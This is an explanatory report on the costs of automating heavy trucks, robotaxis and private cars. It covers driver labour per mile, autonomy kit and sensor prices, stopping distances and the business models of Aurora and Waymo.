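# The Economics of Automating Heavy Trucks and Passenger Cars: Hardware, Insurance and Crash Severity

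## Driverless trucks, robotaxis and private cars: what is compared and how

A driverless truck or car has an autonomy kit made up of the sensors, computer and related hardware that let software do the driving. Automation saves money when the kit and the people who look after the vehicle cost less than the driver did, after allowing for any change in the cost of crashes and insurance.

Judged on driver wages alone, freight trucks look like the vehicles to automate first. Driver labour costs about $1 per mile for a US truck, according to Aurora's *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Aurora, a Pittsburgh company that develops a self-driving system for trucks, has a commercial interest in a high figure, but it took this one from the American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking research body. At that rate, a truck that travels 85,991 miles a year costs its owner roughly $86,000 in driver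 labour.

Robotaxis, driverless cars that sell rides, were in wide service before driverless trucks. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Aurora's chief executive said it had 25 trucks operating at the end of July (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). Why did the cars come first, and when does automating a truck pay?

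### The vehicles, and who gains from automating them

A heavy truck, Class 8 in US terms, has a weight rating above 33,000 lb. US crash statistics use a wider category, the "large truck", which starts at 10,000 lb and so includes many vehicles far smaller than a tractor-trailer. The reference truck is a tractor-trailer loaded to 80,000 lb that travels at 65 mph and covers 85,991 miles a year with one driver. Driving that distance takes about 1,320 hours, so the truck is moving for only 15% of the year. The reference car is a 4,000 lb robotaxi.

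Automating a truck or a taxi removes the driver's wage. Depending on the contract, the saving can go to the developer, the freight company or the customer, and competition will probably turn some of it into lower prices. A taxi driver may earn no more per hour than a trucker but covers few miles in an hour of city traffic, so the wage per mile is high.

Automating a private car saves its owner time rather than a driver's wage. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone drives 12,000 miles a year at an average of 30 mph, which takes 400 hours. If they value an hour free of driving at $15, a car that drives itself is worth $6,000 a year to them. Someone who likes driving gains nothing. The benefit isn't income, so the owner has to pay for the self-driving equipment out of other money. A private car also travels far fewer miles than a truck or robotaxi, so the cost of the equipment is spread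 over less distance.

### What Level 4 means

The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, usually sold as driver assistance, software steers, brakes and accelerates while a person constantly watches the road. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set roads and conditions, with nobody ready to take over. If something breaks, it must reach a minimal risk condition, the safest stopped state it can manage, such as parked on the shoulder. Level 5 removes the limits on roads and conditions.

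For costs, the important distinction is between Level 4 and the levels below it. Driver assistance may prevent crashes, but it doesn't save a driver's wages or free up a private owner's time, because someone still has to watch the road. A supervised robotaxi doesn't save wages either. Tesla's service in Austin still relied on supervision in February 2026, according to New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware*.

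A Level 4 truck may still carry a person. Aurora began commercial driverless runs in May 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked for an observer to return to the cab. Aurora kept calling the runs driverless because the observer does not drive, but the observer is still paid. The trucks Aurora launched in July 2026 need no observer. However, a roadside assistance specialist may sometimes ride in the back seat on longer routes, a spokeswoman told Transport Topics (*Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026). If specialists rode regularly, much of the saving would be lost. The relevant figure is therefore the number of trucks running with nobody aboard, which companies do not always report.

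### Why the cars came first

The driver's wage helps estimate what a driverless truck would be worth, but it is a poor guide to how hard the truck is to build. Paxton (2026) argues in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that highways are easy for human drivers but hard for machines, because what matters for a machine is how bad its rare failures are rather than how often it succeeds. A loaded truck needs a much longer distance to stop than a car and travels faster than a city taxi, so its sensors must detect hazards much further ahead. Aurora's newest long-range lidar, which measures distance with laser light, reaches one kilometre, or 34 seconds of travel at 65 mph.

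Stopping safely is also harder for trucks. A robotaxi stuck on a city street is mostly a nuisance, but a tractor-trailer stuck on a highway can block several lanes or hide the road from drivers behind it. US rules require someone to set out warning devices around a stopped truck. Aurora's driverless trucks have nobody in the cab to do this, so the company had to find another way to warn traffic. Paxton counts this among the main obstacles to Aurora's rollout.

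Regulation partly explains why driverless trucks started more slowly than robotaxis. California issued its first permits to test driverless trucks only in August 2026, to Aurora and its rival Kodiak, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). This delay kept the trucks out of a large market where robotaxis were already carrying passengers. But most other states already allowed driverless trucks, including Texas, where Aurora built its first routes, so the law can't account for the slow start there.

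The industry's record also suggests an engineering explanation. Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, TuSimple retreated from the United States, and another company bought Embark after its shares collapsed. Uber and Waymo both dropped their truck programmes. Waymo's case is the most informative because it was developing both a truck and a car and kept the car.

### Cost per mile

Cost per mile is a vehicle's total cost over a period divided by the miles it drove in that period. Fixed costs, such as the tractor loan, licence fees and the price of the autonomy kit, don't depend on how far the truck drives, so they fall per mile as mileage rises. Fuel and tyre costs increase with mileage, so they stay about the same per mile.

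Take a truck with $60,000 a year of fixed costs and $1.00 a mile of costs that grow with distance (round numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic):

- At 85,991 miles a year: $60,000 ÷ 85,991 = $0.70, plus $1.00, makes **$1.70 a mile**.
- At 225,000 miles a year: $60,000 ÷ 225,000 = $0.27, plus $1.00, makes **$1.27 a mile**.

The higher mileage figure comes from Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), which reports that the driverless trucks Aurora runs for the carrier Werner were averaging more than 4,000 miles a week. Aurora extrapolates from these few good weeks to over 225,000 miles a year, but nobody has yet shown a large fleet holding that pace for a full year.

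It is reasonable to expect driverless trucks to cover more miles, because US law limits a truck driver to 11 hours at the wheel (Aurora, 2026) and then requires 10 hours off duty. Aurora's route between Fort Worth and Phoenix is more than 1,000 miles long, which takes over 15 hours at 65 mph. A lone driver has to stop for the night and finishes in about 25 hours, while a driverless truck needs only the 15 plus any stops for fuel and inspection. Carriers can already avoid the overnight stop by putting two drivers in one cab, but then they pay two people.

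The example above does not account for wear from high mileage. Aurora has designed its new kit to last one million miles, which the reference truck would take more than 11 years to cover. A truck driven 225,000 miles a year would cover that distance in about four and a half years. Once mileage rather than age determines when the kit needs replacing, its cost is no longer really fixed, and driving more no longer lowers the cost per mile. The same is true of the tractor.

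The economic case for driverless trucks is strongest at high mileage. Long-haul drivers are usually paid by the mile, so doubling a truck's mileage doubles the wages a carrier pays to run it. Automation replaces those wages with a cost that is largely fixed, at least until the hardware wears out, so extra miles lower the cost per mile more for a driverless truck than for one with a driver.

### Two ways to sell a driverless truck

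Under *transportation-as-a-service*, the developer is in effect a trucking company. Aurora owns, controls and insures the truck and holds the operating authority (the federal licence to haul freight for hire), and the customer pays to have a load moved. Under *driver-as-a-service*, a carrier buys the truck, runs it in its own fleet and pays a fee per mile for the self-driving system and its support. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on Aurora's results from the Chinese financial site 中财网, is the source for this division of duties. Under driver-as-a-service, the carrier most likely insures the truck, as its owner and operator, though it is harder to say who pays when the software causes a crash.

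The total cost of moving a load need not depend on the business model, but the model affects who bears it. In transportation-as-a-service, the developer pays for the hardware, bears the crash risk and saves the driver's wage. A carrier that buys driver-as-a-service pays a fee instead of that wage and also takes on the risk that the truck sits idle.

Aurora's revenue target depends on high mileage. The company expects to end 2026 with more than 200 driverless trucks and transportation-as-a-service revenue running at about $80 million a year, or about $400,000 a truck. At its target price of just over $2 a mile, each truck would have to cover nearly 200,000 paid miles a year, more than twice what the reference truck does.

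For now Aurora sells transportation-as-a-service, on tractors it bought itself. Trade reports sometimes mix up the labels. The July article on the new trucks filed them under driver-as-a-service, while Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) had put the same tractors under transportation-as-a-service, as Aurora does. Driver-as-a-service is to become the main model in 2027, with room for up to 500 trucks under the older one, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Since customers will then buy the trucks, Aurora expects its own capital spending to fall sharply from about $150 million in 2026. The first big test is Hirschbach Motor Lines, an Iowa carrier that in April 2026 signed a memorandum of understanding, but not yet an order, to own and operate 500 of these trucks, with deliveries from 2027.

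Robotaxi companies have mostly used the equivalent of transportation-as-a-service. Waymo, for example, runs the cars and sells the rides, although passengers in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber.

### Who is operating, and how many vehicles

Waymo's fleet grew from about 2,500 vehicles in February 2026 to 4,000 in October, across 15 US metropolitan areas by the count in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). The fleet is concentrated in a few cities. A Bloomberg estimate, reproduced city by city in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, with only dozens in some newer cities. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Meeting the 2026 target, reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf,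 2026), would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

Waymo's main rivals in the United States are Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, whose driverless services were both much smaller at the start of 2026. The large operators in China are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Each reported having around a thousand robotaxis by early 2026, but those counts are probably out of date by now.

The truck fleets are much smaller. Of the 25 trucks Aurora had operating on July 29, 2026, only a handful were the new International tractors that need no observer. The company had reached 10 driverless trucks in December 2025, then reduced the number to free trucks for testing new routes (*4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, 2026). It planned to have 20 to 25 of the new tractors by the end of September. Reaching the target of 200 by New Year would then require about 13 or 14 more each week. According to Aurora (2026),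 Roush, the firm that fits the kits, was due to reach an annual rate of 1,000 trucks in October, or about 19 a week. The target is therefore within reach if production increased on schedule, but there is little slack for delays.

Kodiak has more trucks, but they do a different job. Paxton, citing the company's second-quarter 2026 results, puts the number at about 35, and they haul sand for oil and gas drilling in constrained environments away from the interstates. In late 2025, Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Kodiak's customer Atlas Energy Solutions was running 10 of them. Kodiak had not started driverless highway service by September 2026 but was aiming to do so by the end of the year. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that the company's safety case, the documented argument that the truck is safe enough to run, was 93% complete. Kodiak's current trucks are good evidence that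 driverless hauling can work commercially, but weaker evidence about a truck traveling at 65 mph among cars.

Volvo Autonomous Solutions, a unit of the Volvo Group, hauls freight between Dallas and Houston for customers including the logistics company DSV. It uses factory-built Volvo trucks running Aurora's system and plans to take people out of the cab in the first quarter of 2027. Bot Auto, a Houston start-up, made a test run between two hubs in the city in 2025 with nobody aboard.

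### The order of the calculation

For the reference truck, the comparison comes down to two costs per mile:

$$C_{\text{driver}} = \frac{F}{M_0} + V + D \qquad\qquad C_{\text{driverless}} = \frac{F + K}{M_1} + V + R + I$$

$F$ is the ordinary truck's fixed cost per year and $V$ its ordinary cost for each mile, including today's insurance. $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the miles it covers in a year with and without a driver. Automation pays when the right-hand cost is lower. The other letters are the unknowns, and the work goes in this order:

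1. Count what the human driver costs per mile, $D$.
2. Price the sensors, the computer and the backup controls (second systems for braking, steering and power), and spread that price over their life to get $K$.
3. Work out what it takes to run the vehicle with nobody in the cab, $R$, including remote assistance, the staff who advise a stuck vehicle from a distance. The same step settles how many miles, $M_1$, the truck can really cover, and how many of them are empty.
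4. Estimate the harm when a truck or a car fails, given that a crash happens.
5. Measure whether driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers do.
6. Turn harm and frequency into the change in insurance and liability cost, $I$, which is negative if the driverless vehicle is cheaper to insure.
7. Put the terms together, find the mileage at which the truck breaks even, and repeat the sum for the robotaxi and the private car.
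8. Sort the inputs that rest on measurement from those that rest on company targets, and see which conclusions survive.

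## Counting what the human driver costs

The average US truck cost $2.336 a mile to run in 2025, of which $1.028, or 44%, was for the driver. These averages come from the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), which surveys trucking companies every year and is also the source of Aurora's figure of about $1 a mile. *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (Wolfe, 2026) lists all nine cost items from the latest set, which ATRI (2026) published in July. The last column below multiplies each item by the reference truck's 85,991 miles, ATRI's average for 2025.

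| Item | Per mile | Per year, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Driver wages | $0.818 | $70,300 |
| Driver benefits | $0.210 | $18,100 |
| Fuel | $0.482 | $41,400 |
| Tractor and trailer | $0.404 | $34,700 |
| Repair and maintenance | $0.215 | $18,500 |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | $9,100 |
| Tyres | $0.050 | $4,300 |
| Tolls | $0.043 | $3,700 |
| Permits and licences | $0.008 | $700 |
| **Total** | **$2.336** | **$200,900** |

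Wages and benefits together come to $1.028 × 85,991, or about $88,400 a year. That is the most a carrier could save on labour by taking the driver out of this truck. (The insurance line covers premiums only, not the claims and legal costs that carriers pay themselves.)

ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) cites federal figures showing that average weekly driver pay in long-distance trucking passed $1,300 in early 2026. That is $67,600 over 52 weeks, roughly matching the $70,300 in the table.

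### Which trucks the average describes

ATRI surveys for-hire carriers, which haul other people's goods, so its figures exclude retailers' own fleets. The sample covers more than 182,000 trucks and 14.67 billion miles, according to The Trucker's *Trucking is getting more expensive. ATRI report explains why* (2026). That works out to about 80,600 miles per truck, somewhat less than 85,991. Parked trucks may explain part of the gap, since carriers had no driver for about 10% of their trucks in 2025. At 80,600 miles, the driver would cost $82,900 a year.

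The mix of carriers matters more. A truckload carrier moves one customer's freight in each trailer, while a less-than-truckload carrier combines shipments from several customers and sorts them at its own terminals. Less-than-truckload carriers made up 47.8% of respondents but only 28% of the industry, according to Transport Topics' *Truck operating costs rose 3.4% in 2025, ATRI finds*. Truckload carriers made up 33.3% of respondents and 57.3% of the industry. Truckload carriers spent an average of $2.21 a mile, and less-than-truckload carriers spent $2.58.

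Driver pay varies as well. *Trucking costs outpaced consumer inflation in ’25* (FreightWaves, 2026) reports that, among fleets of 101 to 250 trucks, truckload carriers paid wages of 72.5 cents a mile and carriers with specialised equipment paid 95.3 cents. With average benefits added to the truckload wage, the reference truck's driver costs about $80,400 a year instead of $88,400. Pay also differs by region, and Wolfe puts it at $0.934 a mile in the Midwest and $1.10 in the Northeast, a difference of about $14,300 a year per truck. The carrier's own payroll is the right basis for judging an actual investment, but for a mid-sized truckload fleet, $80,000 is probably a better starting point than $88,400.

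Some carriers hire owner-operators, drivers who bring their own truck. These drivers earned an average of $2.08 a mile in 2025, according to Overdrive's *Trucking's 2025 operating costs hit all-time high* (2026), but that rate covers the truck as well as the driver. A carrier that replaces an owner-operator with a driverless truck can't count the whole $2.08 as saved labour, because it now has to pay for the truck itself.

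Hiring adds less to the cost of a driver than trucking's high turnover suggests. In 2025 turnover reached 70.7% at truckload carriers with more than 1,000 trucks, while the average starting bonus was $1,733. Even if a carrier paid that bonus every year for every truck, it would add only 2 cents a mile. Advertising and training would add to that.

The saving may also grow. Driver wages rose 2.5% in 2025, slightly less than inflation, but benefits rose 6.6%. In early 2026 carriers told ATRI that wages were up only 1.6%. FreightWaves considered that figure out of date because other measures of driver pay were rising faster.

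### The driver of a ride-hailing car

Uber and Lyft drivers supply their own cars, so their pay covers a vehicle as well as their time. Estimating the cost of their time means finding what they receive per mile and then subtracting the cost of the car.

Two studies give enough detail to do this. HR&Advisors' *Uber Rideshare Driver Earnings and Benchmarking Study* (2025) covers three cities in 2024. Uber paid for it and supplied the data, so its choices about what to count deserve some scrutiny. Parrott and Reich's *Transportation Network Company Driver Earnings Analysis and Pay Standard Options* (2024) analyses more than 18 million Minnesota trips from 2022 for the state government. It is independent of the companies, though it also uses their trip records. The table's speeds and pay per mile are calculated from the studies' figures, and its hours include time spent waiting for a ride request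 and driving to the pickup.

| City | Pay per hour | Average speed | Pay per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 2024 | $27.83 | 19 mph | $1.49 |
| Chicago, 2024 | $29.35 | 19 mph | $1.53 |
| Portland, 2024 | $29.08 | 22 mph | $1.35 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul, 2022 (without tips) | $30.27 | 26 mph | $1.16 |

How much of this is labour depends on how one counts the cost of the car. HR&A Advisors subtracted 33 cents a mile in Chicago, which leaves $1.20. The 33 cents covers fuel, maintenance, wear from the extra miles and the additional insurance, but for drivers who own their cars it leaves out most fixed costs, on the grounds that they would have had a car anyway. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to drive for Uber at weekends, but a robotaxi operator has to buy the whole car, so the full cost should be subtracted here. Parrott and Reich put it at 63.8 cents a mile in early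 2024 for a car driven 35,000 miles a year, including 28.7 cents for the vehicle itself. Subtracting that amount puts the Chicago driver's labour at about $0.89 a mile.

Parrott and Reich used the 2022 IRS mileage rate to estimate that ride-hailing drivers in Minnesota earned $14.48 an hour after expenses, or about $0.56 a mile. So a ride-hailing driver's labour probably costs between $0.56 and $0.89 a mile, a little less than a trucker's $1.028. Slow city driving raises the operator's labour cost per mile, but ride-hailing drivers earn far less per hour than truckers, which roughly offsets this.

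The full-time drivers in the Chicago data worked 43.5 hours and drove 805 miles a week, which comes to about 41,900 miles and $66,800 a year. After subtracting the full cost of the car, roughly $40,000 of that is labour, less than half the figure for the reference truck. However, a robotaxi can work longer than one driver, and one that covers two such shifts replaces about $80,000 of labour a year.

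In Minneapolis–St Paul, drivers had a passenger aboard for 71.7% of their miles and 57.7% of their working time. Pay of $1.16 per mile driven therefore works out to about $1.62 per mile with a passenger.

### Why slow driving makes labour dearer

Labour cost per mile is the hourly wage divided by the speed. A driver who earns $30 an hour costs $3 a mile at 10 mph and 46 cents a mile at 65 mph.

New York City's minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers has this arithmetic built in. From March 2026 the companies must pay at least 68.1 cents a minute plus $1.283 a mile, according to NYC TLC's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026). Parrott and Reich propose the same kind of formula for Minnesota, with the per-minute part paying for the driver's time and the per-mile part mainly for the car. Here is what New York's per-minute rate adds to each mile of a trip:

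| Speed | Minutes per mile | Pay for time, per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 6.0 | $4.09 |
| 20 mph | 3.0 | $2.04 |
| 30 mph | 2.0 | $1.36 |
| 65 mph | 0.9 | $0.63 |

The robotaxi's advantage is therefore largest in dense, slow traffic, where a human driver spends the most paid minutes on each mile.

Trucking companies usually pay drivers by the mile, so a traffic jam costs the driver more than the carrier. CDLLife's *Fuel costs down but trucking ‘severely squeezed’ by low rates* (2025) reports ATRI's 2024 cost figures as $90.89 an hour and $2.260 a mile, which implies an average speed of about 40 mph. At that speed, the 2025 driver costs about $41 an hour and takes 2,140 hours to cover 85,991 miles, compared with 1,320 hours at a steady 65 mph. If ATRI's speed is a fair average for the working day, the driver spends about 38% of those hours on something other than highway cruising.

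### What a private owner gains

Economists price the time a private owner gains by looking at the choices people make. For example, someone who pays a $5 toll to arrive 15 minutes earlier values an hour at $20 or more.

The US Department of Transportation publishes standard values of travel time for judging whether a road or rail project is worth its cost, and USDOT (2024) sets out the wider method for applicants to its grant programmes. The department bases these values on a percentage of hourly income that depends on the purpose of the trip, with a separate value for truck drivers. The federal values for 2026 are $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for personal travel between cities, according to a table from California's transport department (Caltrans, 2026).

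The private car in the earlier example is driven 12,000 miles a year at an average of 30 mph, which takes 400 hours. At $21.80 an hour, that time is worth $8,720 a year, or 73 cents a mile. This overstates the gain from a self-driving car, because the federal value applies to time that a traveller gets back entirely. The owner of a self-driving car still spends 400 hours in it and gains only the difference between driving and riding. The federal guidance does vary the value with conditions. It doubles the value for time spent waiting for transit, presumably because people dislike waiting more than riding. If being free to read or sleep is worth half as much as not travelling at all, the gain falls to $4,360 a year. The half is an assumption, and the true share will differ from person to person. Someone who gets carsick when reading may gain very little.

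Low mileage also raises the hardware cost per mile. Suppose an autonomy kit costs $10,000 and lasts five years (round numbers again, not a price estimate). The kit adds 2.3 cents per mile on the reference truck, 4.8 cents on a car that covers the Chicago full-timer's distance, and 16.7 cents on the private car, about seven times the truck's cost.

### The part of a trucker's job that remains

A truck driver also couples and uncouples trailers, inspects the vehicle, waits at docks, handles paperwork and drives the load through city streets at both ends. Software that can drive from Dallas to Houston doesn't do the dock work. Estimates of driverless savings most often go wrong by counting all $88,400 as saved, even though someone still has to do these jobs.

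The hours at the dock are substantial. Drivers spent an average of 1 hour 49 minutes at each stop to load or unload in 2025, according to CCJ's *Trucking cost per mile sets new record high* (2026). A load has at least two such stops, which makes 3.6 hours. Assume another hour of city driving and half an hour for inspection, coupling and paperwork, and each load takes about 5.1 hours on top of the highway trip. If those hours cost as much as they do now, the labour saved is

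$$S = D \times M_0 \times \frac{t_h}{t_h + t_r}$$

where $D$ is the driver's cost per mile, $M_0$ the truck's annual mileage, $t_h$ the highway hours per load and $t_r$ the remaining hours.

| Highway distance | Highway hours | Remaining hours | Share replaced | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 miles | 3.8 | 5.1 | 43% | $37,900 |
| 500 miles | 7.7 | 5.1 | 60% | $53,000 |
| 1,000 miles | 15.4 | 5.1 | 75% | $66,300 |

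The 500-mile case agrees well with the estimate from ATRI's average speed, in which highway cruising took 62% of the hours. Long routes are better candidates for automation partly because they spread the work at each end over more miles.

These savings are probably too low in one respect, because most of the 5.1 hours is waiting. If a local driver can drop a trailer at a warehouse and leave, nobody has to be paid to wait while it is loaded. Truckload carriers already own about three trailers for every truck, according to ATRI, so many of them could work this way. Without the waiting, 1.5 hours remain on the 500-mile load and the saving rises to about $74,000. But the local driver also has to travel to the next job, and handing over a trailer at the edge of the city adds a step that a single driver avoids. The cost of local work organised this way is part of the cost of running with nobody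 in the cab.

Well before driverless trucks were in service, Viscelli's *Driverless?* (2018) estimated that automation most threatened about 294,000 long-distance drivers whose jobs involve few specialised tasks (quoted in FreightWaves, *Driverless days ahead*). Viscelli left out local pickup and delivery, and work with specialised equipment, as unlikely to be automated soon. He thought then that trucks could drive themselves only on highways because cities were too complex (Penn Today, *Science fiction or the future of trucking?*). Local work would also survive because it includes many tasks other than driving, according to SSTI's summary of the research, *Will advances in autonomous technology degrade job quality in the trucking industry?* (2018).

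The argument about cities has weakened since 2018, because Waymo's cars now carry passengers through heavy city traffic with nobody at the wheel, although backing a 53-foot trailer into a dock is a different problem. The argument about non-driving tasks has held up much better. The count of 294,000 may be too high today, because employment in long-distance trucking is well below its pre-pandemic level. SSTI describes the threatened highway jobs as the industry's best paid and local jobs as some of its worst, with many drivers wrongly classed as contractors. A carrier might therefore do the remaining work for less than $41 an hour, but part of the saving would come at the drivers' expense.

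Automating trucks can still save money when people drive the ends of each trip. *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023) modelled 6,842 loads for the logistics company Ryder, with driverless trucks running between hubs and people driving the first and last miles. It assumed that a driverless mile costs 25% or 40% less than an ordinary one, and found that the whole system, including local driving, cost 20% to 37% less. The total saving is surprisingly close to the assumed discount, given that people still drove part of every trip. Some of it must come from other changes, probably trucks running around the clock and returning empty less often.

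The discount was an input to the model, and a 40% discount would be hard to achieve. At the 2025 cost of $2.336 a mile, a discount that size is 93 cents. Even if the carrier saved the driver's full $1.028 a mile on the highway, it would have 9 cents a mile left for the kit, remote assistance and everything else that replaces the driver. A 25% discount would leave 44 cents.

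## Pricing the sensors, computers and backup controls

According to Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026), self-driving technology currently adds $125,000 to $150,000 to the price of a US truck. At the top of that range, spread over five years at 85,991 miles a year, the technology would cost 35 cents a mile, which is most of the 44 cents a mile that a 25% discount leaves for replacing the driver.

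A Waymo robotaxi's kit should cost less than $20,000, according to Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides*. The truck's kit therefore costs at least six times as much, although both do much the same job.

### What goes on the vehicle

Trucks and robotaxis mostly carry the same types of sensor. Cameras read signs, lane markings and traffic lights. Radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in fog and heavy rain. Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture and doesn't need daylight.

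Waymo lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars in its sixth-generation system, along with microphones that pick up sirens. The fifth generation, on Jaguar cars, had 29 cameras and 5 lidars. For trucks, Aurora (2025) gave only a total of "more than two dozen" lidars, radars and cameras in its first commercial kit. In announcing its second kit, it described better sensors but did not say how many there are. For comparison, the table includes the Level 4 design that the chipmaker Nvidia offers to carmakers, taken from its *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles*.

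| | Cameras | Lidars | Radars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, fifth generation | 29 | 5 | 6 | 40 |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 | 23 |
| Nvidia's design for cars | 14 | 1 | 9 | 24, plus 12 ultrasonic |
| Aurora's first truck kit | – | – | – | more than 24 |

The 42% overall reduction in sensors that some trade reports quote is correct only if the Jaguar also had six radars, which takes the total from 40 to 23. The same reports say Waymo cut the number of radars, which is inconsistent with that figure. Nearly all of the reduction came from cameras. Waymo (2026) explains that its new 17-megapixel cameras cover the surroundings with fewer units than 5- or 8-megapixel ones would, and cost no more than a traditional automotive camera.

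Aurora's truck seems to have about as many sensors as Waymo's car, so the number of sensors can't explain the difference in price.

Aurora's second kit has a new computer with Nvidia chips, in a housing 40% smaller than before, according to Dnistran in *Aurora's New Autonomous Truck Hardware Is Designed To Last One Million Miles*. Small jets of air and water keep the sensors clean. For the third kit, Aurora is working with Nvidia and the German supplier Aumovio on a computer that combines two of Nvidia's Thor chips. Nvidia's design for cars also uses two Thor computers, so truck developers should benefit from the car industry's larger production runs.

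A Level 4 vehicle also needs backups in case something breaks. Aurora's trucks carry an independent second computer that has to be able to drive as well as brake. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) gives the example of a fault in a construction zone, where the truck has to keep going until it finds an open shoulder. The truck needs backup brakes, steering and power for the same reason. If the power steering fails, a human driver can still force the wheel towards the shoulder, but a computer can't steer without a working motor.

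Backup controls are part of the truck rather than the autonomy kit, so estimates of the kit's price can easily leave them out. McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* lists the cost of redundant braking, steering and power separately from the kit's. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that Roush installs the redundant systems on Aurora's new International tractors at the same time as Aurora's hardware.

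### How far ahead a truck must see

A vehicle has to detect an obstacle at least as far away as the distance it needs to stop:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time before the brakes take hold and $a$ the deceleration. The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before it starts to slow down, and the second is the braking distance. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

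US brake standards give a minimum for $a$. On a dry test track, a typical new three-axle tractor must stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 metres) when loaded. A new car must stop from 62 mph within 70 metres. Those limits imply average decelerations of 4.7 m/s² for the truck and 5.5 m/s² for the car. The truck test uses a loaded tractor pulling a trailer without brakes, so it is only a rough guide to an 80,000 lb combination whose trailer has brakes.

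The table assumes the brakes take hold after one second. For wet roads it halves both decelerations, a cautious assumption rather than a test result.

| Vehicle and speed | Before braking | Braking, dry | Total, dry | Total, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 35 mph | 16 m | 22 m | 38 m | 60 m |
| Car at 65 mph | 29 m | 77 m | 106 m | 182 m |
| Truck at 65 mph | 29 m | 89 m | 118 m | 208 m |

On a dry road, the truck at 65 mph needs 80 metres more to stop than the car at 35 mph. Speed accounts for 68 of those metres and vehicle type for 12. The 12-metre figure understates the truck's disadvantage, because most new cars brake much harder than the law requires and can stop from 60 mph in around 40 metres. Such a car needs about 76 metres at 65 mph, 42 fewer than the truck. In that case, speed and vehicle type each explain about half the gap between a city robotaxi and a highway truck.

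Weight has little effect on stopping distance. A heavier vehicle needs more force to stop, but its weight also presses the tyres harder onto the road and increases their grip in proportion, so the two effects cancel out. Trucks take longer to stop than cars mainly because their tyres grip less well and their air brakes take a moment to build up pressure. Weight has a much greater effect on the harm a truck does if it fails to stop in time.

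All these distances are well within the range of current sensors. Waymo's system has a range of up to 500 metres, Aurora's first-generation lidar more than 450 metres, and Aurora's new lidar a kilometre. Even on a wet 6% downhill slope, the truck in the table would need only about 270 metres, so these distances alone don't explain why anyone would pay for a kilometre of range.

Highway trucks need lidar with a long quoted range partly because an emergency stop is a bad way for a loaded truck to avoid an obstacle. Hard braking risks a crash from behind, and changing lanes, which is often better, may require waiting for a gap. A truck that slows gently, at 1 m/s², needs about 450 metres to stop from 65 mph. Lidar also detects dark objects at shorter distances than pale ones, so the quoted range probably doesn't apply to a black tyre lying on the road at night. Aurora stresses that highway trucks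 must spot such poorly reflecting hazards hundreds of metres ahead.

Robotaxis have also driven at highway speeds. Waymo carried passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin until November 11, 2026, when it suspended these rides everywhere. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had banned the cars from freeways that day. Three of them had driven into a construction zone, and video showed another trying to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The cars seem to have misinterpreted what their sensors detected, which longer-range lidar would not fix. Waymo designed its cheaper kit for freeways as well as city streets, so highway speed alone can't explain the truck kit's price.

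### What the prices include

The next table lists the main prices. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* gives the price of an ordinary tractor. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* gives the figures for the Ojai, the van that carries Waymo's sixth-generation system, and quotes the investment bank Morgan Stanley for the totals.

| Item | Price | Status |
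|---|---|---|
| Truck kit, 2026 | $125,000–150,000 | Goldman Sachs estimate |
| Truck kit, 2035 | $35,000–40,000 | Goldman Sachs forecast |
| Aurora's second kit | half the first kit, or less | Company figure, no price in dollars |
| Waymo's sixth-generation kit | under $20,000 | Reported target |
| Ordinary tractor, no trailer | about $200,000 | Press report |
| Ojai without the kit | about $38,000 | Press report |
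| Complete Ojai robotaxi | about $125,000 | Morgan Stanley estimate |
| Complete Jaguar robotaxi | about $200,000 | Morgan Stanley estimate |

The $125,000 figure for an Ojai includes the van, so the comparable truck figure is the $325,000 to $350,000 cost of a tractor with its kit, not the $150,000 cost of the kit alone. Together, the tractor and kit cost nearly three times as much as the Ojai.

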